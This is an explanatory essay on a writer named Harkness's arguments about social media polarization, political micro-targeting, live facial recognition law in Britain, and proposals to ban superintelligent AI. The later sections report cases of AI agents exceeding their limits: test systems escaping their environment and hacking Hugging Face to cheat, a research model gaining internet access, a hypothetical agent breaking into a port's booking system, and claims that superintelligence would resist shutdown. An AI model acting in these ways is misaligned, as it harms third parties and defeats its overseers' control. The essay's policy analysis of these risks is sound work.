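Harkness's claim that identity lies behind online hostility relies on the work of the sociologist Chris Bail, who runs the Polarization Lab at Duke University. Bail knew nobody who had voted for Donald Trump and was astonished when Trump won in 2016. Bail suspected that social media kept people in echo chambers, where they heard only from their own side, and that hearing from the other side would help.

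Bail and colleagues tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). They paid Republicans and Democrats on Twitter to follow, for one month, an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. The Republicans became more conservative. The Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

In the passage Italia quotes, Harkness takes from Bail the idea that leaving the echo chamber led to "a vicious competition of identities". Bail concluded that people use social media more to build an identity than to exchange ideas, so they take an opposing view as an attack on who they are. He also found that each side thinks the other more extreme and hostile than it is. When his team asked people about particular policies away from social media, people agreed more than they expected to.

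This fits Harkness's argument well, and she notes that the same personal dislike appears offline, in surveys about whom people would want their children to marry. But the experiment measured political attitudes, and the link to identity is Bail's explanation. Bail's team also changed what people saw in their Twitter feeds, and some of those people changed their views.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the feed more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. An AI model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and showed more of them to others. Among both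 Republicans and Democrats, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

Two points is a small change, but it appeared within only ten days, and the extension did nothing to alter how anyone understood themselves. The order of a feed therefore has some effect of its own on hostility, and a company can change that order overnight. But people wrote the hostile posts, and others chose to share them. Piccardi's team didn't measure how much of the hostility between the parties X had caused. Bail's explanation may still be the best account of why such posts hurt, but the company decides how many of them each person sees.

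### Campaigning in private

Harkness is less worried than many critics about the power of political micro-targeting. After the votes for Brexit and Trump in 2016, some journalists claimed that Facebook adverts matched to voters' personalities had tricked them. Harkness replies that the methods were "nowhere near as powerful" as Cambridge Analytica claimed. She accepts that the underlying research found real patterns. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported that they could predict traits such as age, sexual orientation and intelligence from what people liked on Facebook, and that liking curly fries went with higher intelligence. But a pattern across thousands of people is weak evidence about any one of them.

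Her scepticism is reasonable, but most of her evidence is about how well software can guess people's personalities. A campaign that tests its adverts can persuade people without knowing their personalities.

She is more troubled by the loss of a shared debate when voters can't see each other's adverts. Italia says she watched *Game of Thrones* partly to join in the conversation about it, and an election used to provide a similar conversation.

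Harkness's own theory doesn't explain this harm very well. A voter may enjoy an advert that speaks to her concerns, but she gains no recognition from her neighbour being unable to see it. Her neighbour can't see it because platforms sell campaigns the ability to send different messages to different groups. A law could remove much of the secrecy by requiring campaigns to publish every version of every advert and whom it targeted, but it couldn't make people read the adverts or discuss them with their neighbours.

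## Who is responsible for facial recognition and AI: Harkness's later articles

*Technology Is Not the Problem* says little about AI. Harkness thinks identity will shape the near future more than AI will, and her interview with Italia turns to AI only near the end. She has since written about cameras that identify people who never signed up for anything, and about AI that does things nobody asked it to do. Both are harder to explain with the book's argument, which traces the trouble to people's own wishes. In 2025 she called for facial recognition to be regulated. In 2026 she called it futile to try to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

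### Leaving the talking to AI

The head of the dating app Bumble had suggested that users' AIs could date each other first, then introduce the humans who seemed to match. Harkness told Italia she found this "very, very odd", because the whole point of dating is to get to know another person. She imagined two AIs getting on when their humans didn't, and starting an affair behind the humans' backs. Her objection fits her distinction between what people are and who they are, since AIs can compare two people's interests and habits, but the people have to meet to find out how they get on.

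She took AI-written email less seriously. She described a cartoon in which a man is pleased that AI can turn his one sentence into an eight-paragraph email, and a woman is pleased that it can turn the email back into one sentence. Her only advice was to check what the AI has written before sending it. Italia said that AI mostly writes things nobody wants to write or read, such as diversity statements, which some places had stopped asking for as a result. Little is lost in such cases, because a rejection letter, unlike a date, does its job no matter who is behind it.

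### Faces on a watchlist

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past with a watchlist, so people can't opt out of it as they can with a dating app. In an article for the website UnHerd, Harkness (2025) begins with Simon Gordon, who owned a London wine bar that had about 15 crimes a month, mostly pickpocketing. The police wouldn't help, so in 2010 he set up Facewatch, a shared CCTV system for businesses. Facewatch now offers shops live facial recognition, which sounds an alert when someone on its private watchlist comes in.

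In 2025 Facewatch wrongly accused a Manchester woman of stealing £10 worth of toilet roll from Home Bargains, a discount chain. She found out only when she went back to the shop, where an alarm sounded and security guards told her to leave. Home Bargains told her to contact Facewatch, which took a long time to answer her emails. Until it did, entering any shop that used its facial recognition system would set off an alert.

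Police use has grown too. Writing in November 2025, Harkness reports that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had made more than 962 arrests with the technology that year. Its watchlist had grown from between 6,000 and 7,000 faces in 2020 to more than 16,000, and can include vulnerable people and victims of serious crime as well as suspects. One van scanned over 50,000 faces in a day. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one face in 10,000, that van would have flagged five innocent people.

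The book describes something closer to a bargain, in which Harkness hands over data and gets a feed that suits her. In a passage printed alongside Italia's interview, she writes that this "wouldn't work at all if I didn't play my part". She could also mislead Twitter by changing her settings. People who pass a camera contribute only their faces, which they can't change. Shops put up signs, which in Harkness's view turn each visit into "an unwitting act of consent".

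"Recognition" also means something different in these articles than in the book. The book describes people's wish for others to see who they are. Facial recognition only checks whether a face matches a record, and Harkness now defends people's freedom to go unrecognised. More accurate software would not satisfy her, because a camera that made no mistakes could leave nobody anonymous.

This helps to explain why she wants a different remedy. Someone can leave social media or put up with being lost in a strange city, but personal courage does little to protect them from a camera on a lamp post. Harkness says privacy in public will not be secure until the law regulates both police and private use of facial recognition. Some of her other remedies depend on that privacy. She wants people to join crowds and start political movements, and she cites a survey from September 2025 in which almost half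 of British adults said they would be unlikely to attend a protest or picket line if live facial recognition was in use.

She still finds a human motive in the fear of crime. In another survey she cites, over half of British adults were comfortable with police using the technology. But the people who feel safer because of the cameras may not be the ones whom guards and police stop by mistake.

Harkness thinks other countries take the matter more seriously. She says EU law bars police from using the technology except to find certain victims and missing people, or to prevent threats to life and terrorist attacks. She leaves out another exception in the EU's AI Act, which lets police look for suspects in some serious crimes. British police often give the same reason for using their cameras, so Britain and the EU differ less than she suggests, although she is right that shoplifting would not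 qualify.

### What British law has done since

A few weeks after Harkness's article, the Home Office opened a consultation on new rules for police use of facial recognition, calling the existing ones "complicated and difficult to understand". Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office accepted that people would need to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and documents from individual forces to understand fully why a camera was on their high street. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police and businesses had both adopted the technology without any specific law to govern it.

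In the meantime the High Court sided with the police. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was walking in central London when the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police’s live facial recognition policy*. Harkness had warned of police officers asking people to prove their innocence because they look like someone else. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the court to rule the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy unlawful.

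Harkness had cited the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which considered the policy incompatible with human rights. The commission intervened in the case, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), but the judges upheld the policy on 21 April 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* explains that they found the policy clear enough, and its safeguards strong enough, to satisfy human rights law. Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal. The ruling weakens Harkness's legal case, but her political case doesn't depend on it, because a lawful practice can still make people less free.

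The Metropolitan Police later fixed facial recognition cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, for a six-month trial. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and that police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The force then planned to install similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

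On 4 November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). These would partly address Harkness's complaint that nobody outside the Metropolitan Police monitors its policy. But according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the proposed Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, while businesses would get a separate code.

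In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page had argued for consistent standards, whoever runs the camera. The Manchester case supports him. If the police make a wrong match, someone can at least complain about the officer, and a court can review the policy. The woman in Home Bargains was sent elsewhere by the shop and got no reply from the company. How much the new code would help someone like her depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

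### Harkness on superintelligence

Harkness wrote about AI itself in an UnHerd (2026) article published on 10 September. That week a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that no other human activity was as dangerous. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had just introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain.

Harkness doubts that AI could end all human life, because people have survived ice ages, plagues, famines and nuclear bombs. This argument is weak, since anyone alive to make it must belong to a species that has survived so far, and none of those disasters could plan. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, a supporter of a ban argues that people "cannot assume the same luck will hold" with a technology they don't control.

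She still takes AI's growing power seriously, writing that it is starting to show a capacity "not for consciousness, but for agency". When given a simple task, it seems to use its initiative to find a solution without regard for laws or morals. This is a large concession, because elsewhere she ties agency to responsibility. She now separates the two, arguing that AI can act but that "the humans setting it in motion" are responsible for both the harm and the benefits.

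She wants governments to prepare to hold AI users accountable and to write laws for particular uses. Her example is medicine, where Britain's regulator had that day called for better regulation of AI products that take doctors' notes or analyse scans. She also wants governments to make airports, power grids and other infrastructure sturdier, and thinks this is a better use of their time than "futile attempts" to stop AI from improving itself and becoming more autonomous.

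### The case for a ban

Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He said such AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The campaign group ControlAI, which drafted the bill, also says we do not know how to control such AI, and adds that building it would risk human extinction.

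In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, Sobel gives a recent example of AI acting on its own. OpenAI was testing AI systems that looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the information they needed. Sobel thinks a superintelligent system would go much further and would resist being shut down.

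ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. It means an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to overpower or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Under the draft:

- Anyone who develops such a system, either on purpose or by recklessly ignoring the risk, commits a crime. So does anyone who intentionally deploys or operates one.
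- Individuals face up to life in prison. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- Research that aims to have AI carry out much of AI research by itself is also a crime, which would outlaw the self-improvement that Harkness thinks nobody can prevent.
- Ministers must seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence worldwide.

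The draft applies well beyond superintelligence. If a developer's work makes a model materially better at breaking into computer systems unaided, the court must presume a substantial risk that the work could help create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer was reckless, but a company that wanted to help defend computer systems could have good reason to worry.

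The bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

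### Acts that nobody ordered

Harkness acknowledges that her principle will be hard to apply. So far, she says, investigators have been able to trace serious cyberattacks to human hackers and fraudsters. But if an AI system disrupts a power grid because that was the easiest way to finish its task, it may be unclear who should go to court or compensate the victims.

Suppose a haulage firm asks an AI agent to get its lorries through a port faster, and the agent breaks into the port's booking system. Both the firm and the developer helped cause the break-in. The firm chose the task and gave the agent internet access, while the developer trained the agent and knew more about how it behaved. Harkness writes of making "users" accountable, but the user may be the person least able to predict what the agent will do.

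People and companies can already be liable under English law for unintended harm caused by AI, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. A professional may be liable for failing to use reasonable care, for example, or the rules on faulty products may apply regardless of fault. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says liability will rest with those who design, deploy and use AI, so the haulage firm and the developer might both have to pay, and a court would have to divide the blame between them.

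A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would settle more of this in advance by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The port could then sue the developer even though nobody had ordered the break-in. This would put the cost on the party best placed to make the agent safer, but a careless user might face too few consequences if the developer paid for everything.

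Sobel's bill applies Harkness's principle more literally than she does. It names humans who must answer for AI, and an employee who contributes to a company's offence can be guilty too. Employees have a defence only if they did not intend to take part in the offence, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The bill also applies before any damage occurs. Compensation after the damage is reasonable for a hacked port, but a company might be unable to pay for a ruined power grid, and if Coxon is right about the danger, there may be no survivors to claim compensation.

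### Fragile infrastructure

Harkness's main argument for focusing on threats other than AI is that Britain's infrastructure already fails without it. A fire at one electricity substation closed Heathrow, and air traffic control broke down in the week she wrote. She also mentions the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which she says lasted "for days on end", though operators restored nearly all the power by the next morning. She concludes that if a fire can close one of the world's busiest airports, "a future superintelligent machine is the least of our worries".

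Her examples support the opposite conclusion. If a small accident can close Heathrow, an AI system would not need to be very powerful to close it deliberately. An intelligent attacker can also adapt, unlike an accident. A second substation protects an airport against a fire in the first, but an attacker can look for a way to disable both.

Repairing weak infrastructure is still a good idea because it helps against fires, storms and human hackers, whatever other countries do about AI. But Britain can also restrict AI. ControlAI's draft requires ministers to plan how government and critical infrastructure would keep running if someone built a superintelligence, and to rehearse those plans every six months. Sobel had also proposed a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes as a last resort. This power may be of little use against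 a system that runs abroad.

### Whether restraint is futile

Harkness calls attempts at prevention futile without giving a reason. One plausible reason is that the draft bill does not punish work done wholly outside Britain, so a company could build the same system in another country. Sobel admits that his bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement". In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Senator Sanders describes a similar proposal, under which an agency would monitor advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Pinsent Masons thought the American proposal unlikely to get far in Congress.

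Events since Harkness wrote make "futile" look too strong. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A leading developer can therefore stop when it sees a reason to. But this was one company, and it paused for less than two weeks to improve its controls before resuming.

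On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The same day, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a pact. The MPs and peers had asked him to use the presidency to pursue a treaty, but he did not take up the ban they proposed.

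None of this binds anyone, and competing companies have good reason to break a voluntary limit. Harkness may well be right that Britain can't stop superintelligence by itself. But she doesn't discuss the less ambitious aim of slowing its development or making companies prove that they can control each new system.

Harkness calls one policy futile but wants governments to do other things about AI, so she isn't a fatalist. But she argues elsewhere that people shape technology, and if they do, they should be able to decide not to build some of it. She could reply that too many people want what AI offers, but that would make a ban difficult rather than futile. In her review of Kucharski's book, she defends acting before success is proven. By that standard, Sobel can ask Britain to go first without proving that other countries will follow.
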